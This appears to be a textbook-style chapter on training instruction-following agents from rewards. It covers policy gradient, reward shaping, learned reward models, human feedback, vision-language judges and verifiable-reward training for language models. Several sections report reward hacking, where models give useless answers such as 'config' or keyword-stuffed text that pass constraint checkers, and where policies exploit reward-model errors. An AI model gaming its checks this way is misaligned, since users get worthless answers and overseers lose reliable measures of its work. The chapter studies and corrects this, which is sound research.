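$$V(\theta) = \sum_h r(h)\,p(h \mid \theta), \qquad p(h \mid \theta) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\;p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Nobody can add up all possible histories, but it is possible to estimate in which direction to change the weights. The derivative of any positive function $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so

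$$\nabla V = \sum_h p(h \mid \theta)\, r(h)\, \nabla \log p(h \mid \theta).$$

This is an average over the histories that the policy itself produces, and a program can estimate it by running the policy. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum. Half of the terms in that sum describe how Windows responds to a click, and since they don't contain $\theta$, their derivative is zero. What remains is

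$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\left[r(h)\sum_t \nabla \log p(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\right].$$

The learner can therefore improve without predicting what a click will do. This helps in Windows, where the File menu opens a different submenu in every application, as Branavan points out.

For the policy above, the derivative of $\log p(a \mid s;\theta)$ is the chosen action's features minus the average features of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. After each attempt, the learner makes the update

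$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r(h)\sum_t\Big(\phi(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{a'}p(a' \mid s_t;\theta)\,\phi(s_t,a')\Big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size. This method, called policy gradient, often needs only one attempt per document.

Suppose the instruction is "click Run" and the only candidates are the menu items Run and Help. Each item has two features. The first is 1 if its label matches a word in the instruction, and the second is 1 if the item is currently highlighted. Help is highlighted, so Run has the features $(1, 0)$ and Help has $(0, 1)$. With both weights at zero, each click has a probability of 0.5, and the average features are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

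The policy happens to click Run and gets a reward of 1. The difference between Run's features and the average is $(0.5, -0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$, these numbers become the new weights, and the probability of clicking Run rises to $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.73. A second rewarded click on Run would raise it to about 0.82. The steps shrink as Run becomes more likely, because the average gets closer to Run's features.

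If the policy had clicked Help first and got a reward of −1, the difference would have been $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Multiplying this by −1 gives the same new weights as before, so the policy can learn from a mistake as well as from a success. But the reward is the only information in the update about what "Run" means, so if the program had wrongly given the click on Help a reward of 1, the probability of clicking Run would have fallen to 0.27.

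An article takes about ten actions, and the reward applies to the whole history. One wrong click can turn the reward negative, and the update then also makes the nine good clicks less likely. The good clicks should eventually become more likely because they appear more often in successful histories, but this takes many attempts. Branavan and colleagues ran Windows in a virtual machine so that they could save its state and reset it quickly. They also made extra updates from each attempt, using the rewards for its later portions and alternative ways of dividing the words among the same clicks. Even so, the method only guarantees a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change would improve.

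### What the Windows reward measured

Branavan and colleagues decided not to base the reward on whether the computer problem in a help article was fixed at the end, for example whether the temporary folder was gone. This was the obvious reward, but checking it automatically was a hard problem in itself. Every article has its own goal, so each would presumably have needed its own test.

The reward is based on a check for dead ends. When the policy reaches a new sentence, a program compares the sentence's words with the labels on the screen. If no word is close in spelling to any label, as when a sentence mentions a "Run" item and nothing on the screen has a similar name, the policy has probably misread an earlier sentence, and the attempt gets −1. If there is a match, the reward is positive. It grows with the share of words that the policy assigned to actual commands and shrinks with the number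 of actions, so the policy gains nothing by ignoring most of the text or adding unnecessary clicks.

A program computed this reward from the words of the article and the labels on the screen. No person judged the attempts, and the program had no information about the article's purpose. Suppose the instructions are to clear a certain checkbox and then click OK. A policy that clears the wrong checkbox still passes the check, because the OK button is still on the screen. A wrong final click also goes undetected, because there is no later sentence to check. Branavan and colleagues acknowledge that false matches can hide errors, but they only need the reward to correlate with correct actions.

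The other experiment used Crossblock, a puzzle game with written tutorials. The player clears a grid of squares by drawing straight lines, each of which must cross an exact number of squares, from two to seven depending on the puzzle. A tutorial describes the moves in phrases such as "the bottom four from the second column from the left". A program can easily check whether the player has won. The reward was −1 if an attempt ended in a position from which the puzzle could no longer be solved. For a solved puzzle, the reward was positive and proportional to the share of tutorial words the policy had used.

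Unlike the Windows program, the Crossblock program could measure success exactly because it took its information from the game board. But success in every puzzle means an empty grid, regardless of the tutorial's instructions, so only the part of the reward that counts words depends on the text.

### When the annotation becomes the reward

If the training documents do come with their correct actions, the reward $r(h)$ can be 1 for reproducing them exactly and 0 otherwise. The equivalence with supervised training that Branavan and colleagues point out takes only one line to show. Provided that the same click always has the same effect, only one history earns anything, the annotated history $h_d$, and the expected reward for document $d$ reduces to a single term:

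$$\sum_h r(h)\,p(h \mid \theta) = p(h_d \mid \theta).$$

Supervised training by maximum likelihood also raises this probability. Branavan and colleagues used this reward for their fully supervised comparison, which let them test different training signals without changing the policy or the learning algorithm.

For a collection of documents, the two objectives differ slightly, because reinforcement learning adds up the probabilities $p$ of success, whereas maximum likelihood adds up their logarithms. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the difference for any task with a reward of 0 or 1. Since the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, maximum likelihood gives more weight to hard inputs. It multiplies the update for an input by 100 if the policy succeeds on it 1% of the time, but only by 2 if the policy succeeds half the time.

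A policy that succeeds every time maximises both objectives, but when that is impossible, different policies can maximise each one. In the example of 100 cup scenes, demonstrators moved the red cup 70 times and the blue one 30 times. If the policy moves the red cup with probability $q$, its expected reward for matching the demonstrator is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$. This is greatest at $q = 1$, when the policy always moves the red cup, whereas the sum of logarithms is greatest at $q = 0.7$, as in ordinary imitation.

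*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a small fix to the standard method. The learner makes several attempts at each input and averages the updates over only the successful ones. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, it divides by 2 instead of 100, so each success has 50 times the influence it would have in the standard method. The objective gets closer to maximum likelihood as the learner makes more attempts at each input. If every attempt at an input fails, the learner gets no guidance from that input.

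Recorded actions also have a large practical advantage here. A policy that picked at random among 27 candidate actions at each step would reproduce a ten-action annotation about once in 200 trillion attempts. A supervised learner doesn't have to find the right sequence by luck, because it can directly raise the probability of each recorded action.

### How well did reward alone work?

Branavan and colleagues split 128 Windows articles into 70 for training, 18 for choosing settings and 40 for testing. They split the 50 puzzle tutorials into 40 for training and 10 for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. They wrote out the correct actions for the test documents by hand, and counted an action as correct if both its command and its object matched the handwritten one. The partly annotated training sets had correct actions for 20 of the 70 articles and 10 of the 40 tutorials,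 and the learner used automatic rewards for the rest.

| Training signal | Windows actions | Whole Windows articles | Puzzle actions | Whole puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 12.8% | 0% | 8.1% | 11.1% |
| Automatic reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| Reward plus some annotations | 72.3% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| All documents annotated | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.2% | 63.0% |

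A policy trained with a crude check for dead ends came within 11 percentage points of full supervision on individual Windows actions, and adding annotations for 20 articles closed about 70% of the remaining gap. Part of this success must come from the articles themselves, because they often name the label the reader has to click. But a rule that always left-clicked the first object named in the text got only 28.7% of the actions right, so the policy had learned considerably more than this rule.

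The figures for whole articles are less certain. The three trained policies completed 15, 19 and 21 of the 40 test articles, and neither increase was statistically significant. On the puzzles, full supervision kept a clear lead of almost 18 points, even though the puzzle reward could detect success exactly and the Windows reward could not. A learner rewarded for winning gets little information about which of its moves the tutorial described.

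The reward-only policy also matched words to actions less accurately. In the Windows articles it carried out correctly from start to finish, it linked 81.9% of the words to the right actions, compared with 98.9% for the policy trained with 20 annotated articles. Artzi and Zettlemoyer's route followers had a similar weakness.

To measure how much the tutorials helped, Branavan and colleagues trained a version of the puzzle policy without text features. It solved 34% of the puzzles, compared with 11.1% for random play and 45.3% for the policy that used the tutorials. All the puzzles share one goal, so a policy can learn which moves tend to clear a grid without any text. About two-thirds of the improvement over random play therefore required no reading, and the tutorials added the remaining 11 points.

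### Rewarding the right final position

The puzzle reward was the same for every tutorial. In a simulated world with many possible goals, designers can store the correct final position with each instruction so that the reward depends on the instruction.

Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a board with up to 20 blocks, marked with company logos or digits. A typical instruction is "Place Toyota block just to the right of The SRI Block". At each step, the policy receives a camera image of the board and either moves one block a short way in one of four directions or stops. This gives it 81 possible actions, and an average task takes about 15 steps.

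The reward is 1 for stopping with the blocks in the right place and −1 for stopping anywhere else or attempting an impossible move. Any other step gives a reward of −0.02. The simulator computes the reward from the exact positions of the blocks and the goal position stored with the instruction. The policy is not given these positions and has to work from the image and the instruction. After training, it needs no reward.

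Early in training, a policy that moves blocks at random almost never reaches the goal and stops there, so it gets plenty of penalties and no success to learn from. Misra and colleagues deal with this by reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. If $\phi_1(s)$ is minus the distance from the goal, measured in block widths, a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra amount

$$F_1 = \phi_1(s') - \phi_1(s).$$

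Moving the Toyota block from 5 block widths away to 4.5 gives a reward of 0.5, and moving it back gives -0.5, so the policy can't gain reward by moving a block back and forth. A 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues guarantees that adding terms of this form doesn't change how policies rank by total reward. This design seems to have helped, because when Misra and colleagues replaced the original reward with a plain penalty for distance, training failed to converge and the policy did worse than one that never moved.

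Distance alone can mislead when another block is in the way and the only route first leads away from the goal. A second shaping term therefore gives extra reward for taking the same action as a demonstration when the blocks are in nearly the same positions. The team generated these demonstrations with a program that computed the shortest path from the start to the goal, rather than having people record them.

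The theorem applies to policies trained on total reward, but Misra and colleagues trained theirs to maximise the immediate reward of each action, because this takes less data. On the test instructions, their policy left the blocks an average of 3.78 block widths from their goals, compared with 4.95 for supervised learning from the demonstrations, 5.69 for ordinary policy gradient with the same shaped reward, and 6.23 for doing nothing. Misra and colleagues suggest that the supervised policy's errors compounded in the way Ross and colleagues describe. A policy that learns from its own attempts gets practice in situations that no demonstration covers.

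The best policy in these results still used demonstrations, first in a brief round of supervised training and then in its shaping term. When Misra and colleagues removed both and left only the goal positions, the error in development tests rose from 3.60 to 5.45, which was worse than supervised learning (4.65) and close to doing nothing (5.95). Demonstrations for 12.5% of the training examples restored most of the benefit, so some recorded behaviour was evidently necessary here, but not much.

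The policy also often came close to the goal and then failed to stop. It used all 40 permitted steps in 55.2% of development trials, although the demonstrations averaged about 15. A policy has to reach the goal to learn that stopping is rewarded there and not in neighbouring positions, and this one seldom reached it in training.

### Learning spatial words from a reward

In *Representation Learning for Grounded Spatial Reasoning*, Janner, Narasimhan and Barzilay (2017) trained an agent with rewards instead of demonstrations. The map is a 10-by-10 grid of grass and water, with objects such as rocks, horses and a star. An instruction might be "Reach the cell above the westernmost rock". The agent gets a reward of 3 for reaching the correct cell and −1 for stepping in water, and each episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 75 steps.

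The simulator can give the reward of 3 because the team chose each goal before anyone described it. They picked a grass cell at random, showed it to crowd workers, and asked them to describe its position using the objects around it, as in "above the westernmost rock". The program stored the cell as the goal for that description. The team collected 3,308 descriptions over 200 maps.

Instead of adjusting action probabilities directly, the learner estimates a value for every cell, meaning the future reward that the agent can expect from there under instruction $x$:

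$$V(s,x) = \max_a \Big[R(s,x) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a,x)\,V(s',x)\Big].$$

$R$ is the reward and $T$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from cell $s$ to cell $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, so a cell ten steps from the goal is worth about 1.8 if there is a dry route, and the goal itself is worth 3. The agent moves towards cells with higher values. The cell with the highest value also shows where the learner has placed the goal, so the team could check its interpretation of a sentence separately from its behaviour.

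The network that estimates these values uses the sentence in two ways. It turns one part of the sentence's vector into a small filter and slides it over the map to detect local patterns, such as a cell with a rock directly below it. Another part of the vector supplies three numbers. Two of them set north-south and east-west slopes across the whole map, and the third raises or lowers the whole map. A slope towards the west can pick out the westernmost of several rocks, which a three-by-three-cell filter cannot do.

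On new maps, the learner's predicted goal was off by an average of 2.18 cells for instructions with local references and 3.35 for those with global ones such as "westernmost". The best comparison system was off by 4.71 and 6.13. Janner and colleagues also trained the same network with supervision, using the true value of every cell. This made its value estimates more accurate but its goal predictions slightly worse, at 2.34 and 3.81 cells. So in this small world, a reward did replace detailed supervision. A short walk across a grid is much easier to discover by chance than the right series of block moves, which probably explains much of the difference from Misra and colleagues' results.

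The scores for behaviour were less informative than those for goals. Janner and colleagues measured the reward each system earned on a scale from 0 for random movement to 1 for perfect movement. Their system scored 0.87 on local instructions, but one comparison system still scored 0.80 while misplacing the goal by an average of 5.73 cells. This is probably because an agent can gain much of the possible improvement over random movement by staying out of the water, which doesn't require reading the instruction. The blind Crossblock policy also earned reward without reading instructions.

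They found another sign of this when they tested their model on instructions for arranging blocks into a shape. The model predicted later moves in each sequence better than earlier ones. Near the end, the partly built shape often shows where the next block belongs, so the instruction adds little information.

### What "known" assumes

With a known reward function, designers don't need to record actions, but they still need a way to score behaviour for every instruction in the training set. Misra et al. and Janner et al. could do this because every sentence came with its correct final position. That position is also a label, and people had to write a sentence for each one. Like the final positions that Artzi and Zettlemoyer's system learned from, these labels take less work to produce than full demonstrations, but the number needed still grows with the number of instructions.

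Branavan and colleagues avoided such labels by writing one rule for all the Windows articles and another for all the Crossblock puzzles. The first checked for matching words and the second mainly checked for an empty grid, so neither tested whether the policy had done what the particular text asked. In these experiments, a reward that depended on an instruction's meaning required an answer stored with that instruction.

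A program that writes an instruction can also check whether the agent followed it, so no one has to record the correct actions. For example, it can choose a red hat in a simulated room, generate the sentence "Go to the red hat" and reward the agent for arriving there. Luketina and colleagues report that most research combining language with reinforcement learning used artificial sentences like this, partly because they make data easy to obtain. But people who instruct a robot in their own words don't supply a reward function. Luketina and colleagues write that wider use requires an automatic way to judge whether the agent has completed the task. Some researchers have tried to learn the reward function from examples.

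The instruction also has to have one correct answer. Janner and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe a goal cell and then find it again from their own descriptions, which removed most of the ambiguous or badly specified ones. Without this check, the simulator would have penalized the agent for reasonable readings of vague sentences. But the check also meant that the agent trained almost entirely on instructions that were sufficient on their own to identify the goal.

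## What happens when the reward is unknown or checks less than the instruction asks?

People can often recognise a finished task without being able to write a rule for it. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) give the example "Build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere on the board and face any way, with blue blocks scattered around it. A reward program would have to accept all of these arrangements and reject everything else. The researchers instead trained a network to recognise success from examples and used its output as the reward.

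The method, AGILE, trains two networks at the same time, a policy and a reward model. The reward model, $D(c,s)$, estimates the probability that state $s$ fulfils instruction $c$. At each step the policy gets a reward of 1 if $D(c,s)$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and it learns from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward model needs examples of both success and failure. The successes come from a fixed collection $\mathcal{G}$ of instructions, each with a picture $g$ of a correct final state. Such a picture doesn't show how to get there, so it contains less information than a demonstration. The failures cost nothing, because the program saves the states that the policy visits in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ and labels them all as failures. Training minimises

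$$\mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\left[-\log(1-D(c,s))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{G}}\left[-\log D(c,g)\right].$$

### Exploiting the reward model's mistakes

The policy learns to reach whatever states the reward model accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Suppose the cup is near the top of the frame in every example picture for "put the red cup on the shelf". The reward model may also accept a picture of the arm holding the cup up in front of the shelf. Holding the cup there earns the same reward as shelving it and is easier, so the policy learns to do that.

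AGILE has a defence against this. Pictures of the held-up cup go into the buffer as failures, and the reward model learns to reject them. But the buffer also fills up with real successes as the policy improves, and these carry the same label. If a picture makes up a share $p_+$ of the success examples and $p_-$ of the buffer, the loss is lowest when

$$D = \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}.$$

Suppose pictures of the cup correctly on the shelf make up 2% of the success examples and, early in training, 0.1% of the buffer. $D$ is then about 0.95 for these pictures. Once the policy often succeeds, they might make up 3% of the buffer. $D$ falls to 0.4, and the policy no longer gets a reward for doing the right thing.

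Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the saved states by $D$ and discard those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be real successes. They got their best results by keeping only the lowest 25%. When they kept more, the policy learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many states is also risky, because it can remove failures that the reward model wrongly scores as successes, which are the most useful failures for training it.

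The AGILE experiments used a five-by-five grid with coloured blocks and 990 instructions in a formal language, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. In the first 20 million steps, the reward model's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50%, depending on how much of the buffer was kept. The false positives seem to have helped, perhaps because the early, easy rewards gave the policy something to learn from. AGILE ended with a success rate of 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the best policy trained on a hand-programmed true reward. It needed more than 100,000 example pictures to do this well, and with 8,000 it reached about 60%.

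For another task, arranging four blocks into a shape such as a line or a square, the researchers wrote no reward program and judged 200 final arrangements by eye. The policy succeeded in 92% of episodes when the board held only the four necessary blocks, but in 24% when it also held four blocks of another colour. The policy usually began building the correct shape and then got stuck behind the extra blocks.

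A reward model can also train a policy for a changed environment. When Bahdanau and colleagues made the red squares immovable, success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training against the old reward model, kept frozen, raised it to 69.3%. But a frozen model can no longer learn from behaviour that fools it, so the policy can exploit any mistakes the model still makes.

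### Reward from the person giving the instruction

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) takes the reward from the people using the agent. In their game, a human leader and a software follower collect matching sets of cards in a simulated 3D world. The leader types an instruction, watches the follower carry it out, and can press a "good" or "bad" button at any time.

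People press late and irregularly, so a program has to work out which action each press refers to. If $w_i$ is the time when action $i$ starts, and press $j$ comes at time $t_j$ with value $f_j$ (+1 or −1), the reward is

$$r_i = \operatorname{sgn}\sum\{f_j : w_i < t_j - 0.2 \le w_{i+1}\}.$$

The 0.2 seconds allow for human reaction time. Two "good" presses and one "bad" press during an action give it a reward of 1. If the presses cancel out, or there are none, the action gets no reward.

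Only 63.1% of actions got a reward this way. People may wait to see where the follower is going before they judge it, so the program also copies a reward back to unrewarded actions up to eight steps earlier. This raised the share to 82.2%. The researchers counted about 7% of the rewards as wrong.

The learner updates the policy with $r_i\,c\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i)$, which is the policy-gradient update with an extra factor,

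$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a_i)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{then}}$ is the policy that took the action, and $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the policy in training. Without the factor $c$, the update can become very large as a punished action becomes rare, because $\nabla\log\pi$ has $\pi$ in its denominator. The factor $c$ shrinks at the same rate as $\pi$, which cancels this growth.

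The follower started with demonstrations from 456 games between people, then went through eleven rounds of play and retraining. Crowd workers judged that it carried out 66.7% of instructions correctly in the first round and 82.1% in the last. Players had also learned how to talk to it, so Suhr and Artzi randomly assigned players to the original follower or the final one, without telling them which. The original scored 70.4% and the final one 83.6%, so most of the improvement came from training.

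In a shorter experiment, user feedback was about as useful as demonstrations from the same number of games. It also improved a much weaker follower from 34.8% to 64.2% over five rounds. But in the first round, players rated only 2% of their games with that follower positively, and few people would choose to use such a product. The eleven-round experiment cost $15,944, or about 34 cents per instruction.

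Live feedback can capture what a leader meant but left out of the instruction, which no check of the instruction's text can capture. For example, a leader who meant the red card but forgot to say so can still press "bad" when the follower picks up the blue one.

### Vision-language models as judges of robots

A robot may need thousands of attempts to learn a task, and having a person score each one is expensive. Many researchers now give the instruction and a video of each attempt to a vision-language model and use its output as the reward.

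In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole episode from 1 to 5. Large robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so the team had to create examples of failure. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress.

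The team trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which placed first and fourth among 22 models tested on 2,831 real-robot episodes. They beat much larger models, though no model did well on every kind of task. The test episodes came from the same collections as the training episodes, which probably gave the team's models an advantage. A real robot succeeded more often when trained on scores from the 8-billion-parameter model than on scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than when trained on scores from people.

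Lee and colleagues also compared reward models in simulation, where they could compute the true reward. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83). Policies learned faster from models that scored progress than from models that only judged success or failure.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports less favourable results. It tested how well 13 models could tell successes from failures in 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on parts making contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones, so the advantage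 of specialised training in *RoboReward* may not carry over to unfamiliar data.

To see what 0.77 could mean in training, suppose a robot succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge is right about 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures. The judge then rewards 77 successes and 207 failures, so almost three-quarters of the rewards are for failed attempts. The robot can still learn if the errors are random, because a success is more than three times as likely to earn a reward as a failure. But if the judge always accepts one kind of failure, such as a plug resting against its socket, the robot can learn to produce that failure every time.

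*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same trajectory when the instruction is paraphrased.

### Programs that check constraints in text

For some instructions to language models, part of the reward is known exactly. If the user asks for an answer that mentions a word at least three times, a few lines of Python can count the occurrences. Training a model with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

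Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, took ordinary requests from a public dataset and appended up to six constraints to each. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict of the program that checks constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the designers choose. If a verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the multipliers and weights are all 1, a response that satisfies four of five constraints earns 4. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

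The team measured the effect on two benchmarks. IFEval uses 25 kinds of constraint, all in the training data. IFBench, which the team built, has 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that were absent from the training data. An 8-billion-parameter version of the open language model TÜLU 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, it improved from 7.0% to 48.1%.

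The model therefore learned more than the particular constraints it trained on, although it still failed on more than half of the new ones. Models also generalized imperfectly to new values of familiar constraints. Those trained with sentence limits between 20 and 40, and with similarly shifted values for other constraints, did worse on IFEval than models whose training included the test's own ranges.

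The TÜLU model's general answers got worse. Its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

### A useless answer with full marks

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, separate each prompt into a request $x$ and its constraints $c$. One prompt gives a short Python function that builds a configuration class from another function's parameters, asks what the function does, and ends with the constraint "The response should not repeat any word more than 5 times."

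The checker uses only the response and this constraint. It counts how often each word occurs and passes the response if no word occurs more than five times. The original model explained the function in three sentences and passed. After training with verifiable rewards, the model answered only "config", which also passed and earned the same reward. A language model that judged answer quality gave the explanation 7 out of 10 and "config" 1 out of 10.

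Nothing in the check favoured "config" on this prompt. But when a constraint limits repetition, each added sentence is another chance to break it, so very short answers are safer on average. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Branavan and colleagues' 2009 word-matching reward left a similar gap between the score and the purpose of the text.

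Other constraints produce long, useless answers. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a model that was told to solve a pricing problem for a flower shop in at least 972 words, use "interview" at least five times and include certain other keywords. The sample of its answer repeats the required words over and over and does not attempt the problem.

Commercial-scale models do this too. When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with no constraint, its answer averaged 9.33 out of 10 from three language-model judges. When they added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which satisfied the checker but scored 2.00 with the judges. Among the leading models they tested, those that satisfied more constraints on IFBench tended to give worse answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench's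 constraint scores alone, so it counts such answers as successes.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, a rule that would make even a very good writer's summary worse. Comparing models before and after training is better evidence of how training affects quality, because both are given the same constraints. In all three pairs of released OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues examined, the one trained with verifiable rewards satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the other. OLMo's training also included other tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint reward.

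Yoon and colleagues trained three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, rewarding them only for satisfying the constraints. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training, so satisfying more constraints doesn't fully explain the drop.

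### Adding a judge to the checker

One remedy is to have another model assess what the checker can't. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model trained on general preferences. If a response received any reward from the checker, they added 1 to that reward when the reward model scored the response above 7 and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. This kept the AlpacaEval 2 score at 31.6, close to its original 33.5, but the IFBench score rose only to 30%.

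In *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), code checks the "hard" constraints, such as length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges the "soft" ones, such as style. The code and the model each give a score of 1 if the response satisfies all the constraints they check and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of the two scores.

To test each part, they used pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked the better one in 60.6% of pairs and QwQ in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code was right in 13.2% of pairs and QwQ in 48.1%. Ties presumably count as failures, which would explain scores so far below 50%. The combination was right in 58.1% of all pairs. Although this judge is weak, training with it raised an earlier version of TÜLU 3 from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, and from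 33.2% to 54.7% on a benchmark of system prompts, which its training data did not include.

Removing the language model QwQ from the reward hurt performance more than removing the code checks did on most measures. About 78% of the constraints in the training data were soft. Training on the code checks alone lowered a model's score from 63% to 59% on CFBench, a benchmark that covers a wide range of constraints.

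Averaging the two scores can still reward the answer "config". If the prompt also asked for a friendly style, "config" would presumably fail that constraint but still earn 0.5 for passing the hard one. Multiplying the scores, which Peng and colleagues mention as an option, would give it 0. Even then, a judge of style and content constraints may not test whether the response answers the request.

### A bonus for likely answers

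Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no extra judge. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response $y$ to a given prompt is proportional to the product of two factors. One is $p(y \mid x)$, how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone. The other is the probability that the constraints hold for that response. A checker stands in for the second factor, but nothing in the reward represents $p(y \mid x)$. Yoon and colleagues estimate this missing factor with the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the average log-probability of each token:

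$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Simply adding a bonus for high likelihood fails, because the policy learns to repeat phrases, which are very predictable. Their method, CALIF, therefore sets two bounds for each prompt. The lower bound $\ell_0$ is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the request with its constraints, and the upper bound $\ell_1$ is that of its answer to the request alone. If $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints satisfied, and $\ell_0$ is no higher than $\ell_1$, the reward is

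$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0,\\ r_{\text{ver}} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{ver}} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.8, and three responses all satisfy the constraint. A terse, improbable response with $\ell = -5$ gets a reward of 1, a normal explanation with $\ell = -1.2$ gets 1.1, and a repetitive response with $\ell = -0.4$ gets 0. The 0.1 bonus is small, but GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so when all of them pass the checker and none is too predictable, only the bonus determines which become more likely.

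The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B without its reasoning mode, show what each part of the reward does.

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
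| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Averaged over five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. It prevented the average loss of quality but kept only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain presumably came from answers like "config". On three other benchmarks, which also test requirements that no simple program can check, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the checker alone did so in 14.

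A more familiar safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, did worse. When the penalty was strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's answer quality, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%, barely above its starting level.

CALIF doesn't remove the incentive to give a useless answer when that is the only kind that passes. If the full explanations break the word limit and "config" doesn't, "config" still earns 1 and the explanations earn 0. CALIF also relies on the original model for what counts as a plausible answer, so it can't be expected to improve answers much beyond that model's level. Training with a stronger language model as the judge gave higher answer quality than CALIF in both settings where Yoon and colleagues compared them (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but satisfied fewer constraints. Those quality scores also came from a language model, which used the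 same grading prompt as the judge in training.

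## Does a robot that completes the task follow the words?

A robot's success test can have the same gap as the checker that accepted "config". The test can confirm that the red cup is on the shelf, but not that the word "red" affected which cup the robot chose. Suppose the corpus contains hundreds of episodes with this table and these two cups, and the red cup ends up on the shelf in all of them. A policy that ignores the instruction and always moves the red cup will pass whenever the instruction asks for the red cup, and fail when it asks for the blue one.

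Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use information theory to explain why imitation can produce such policies.

### How much can the words add?

The entropy $H(L \mid v)$ measures how much uncertainty remains about the instruction $L$ once the picture $v$ is known, averaged over the corpus. If the table with two cups comes with "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, $H(L \mid v)$ is 1 bit. If the split is 70 to 30, it is about 0.88 bits, and if the command is always "red", it is zero.

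The recorded action $a$ may remove some of this uncertainty, because an arm that moves towards the blue cup reveals which command it got. The amount it removes is the conditional mutual information,

$$I(L; a \mid v) = H(L \mid v) - H(L \mid a, v) \le H(L \mid v).$$

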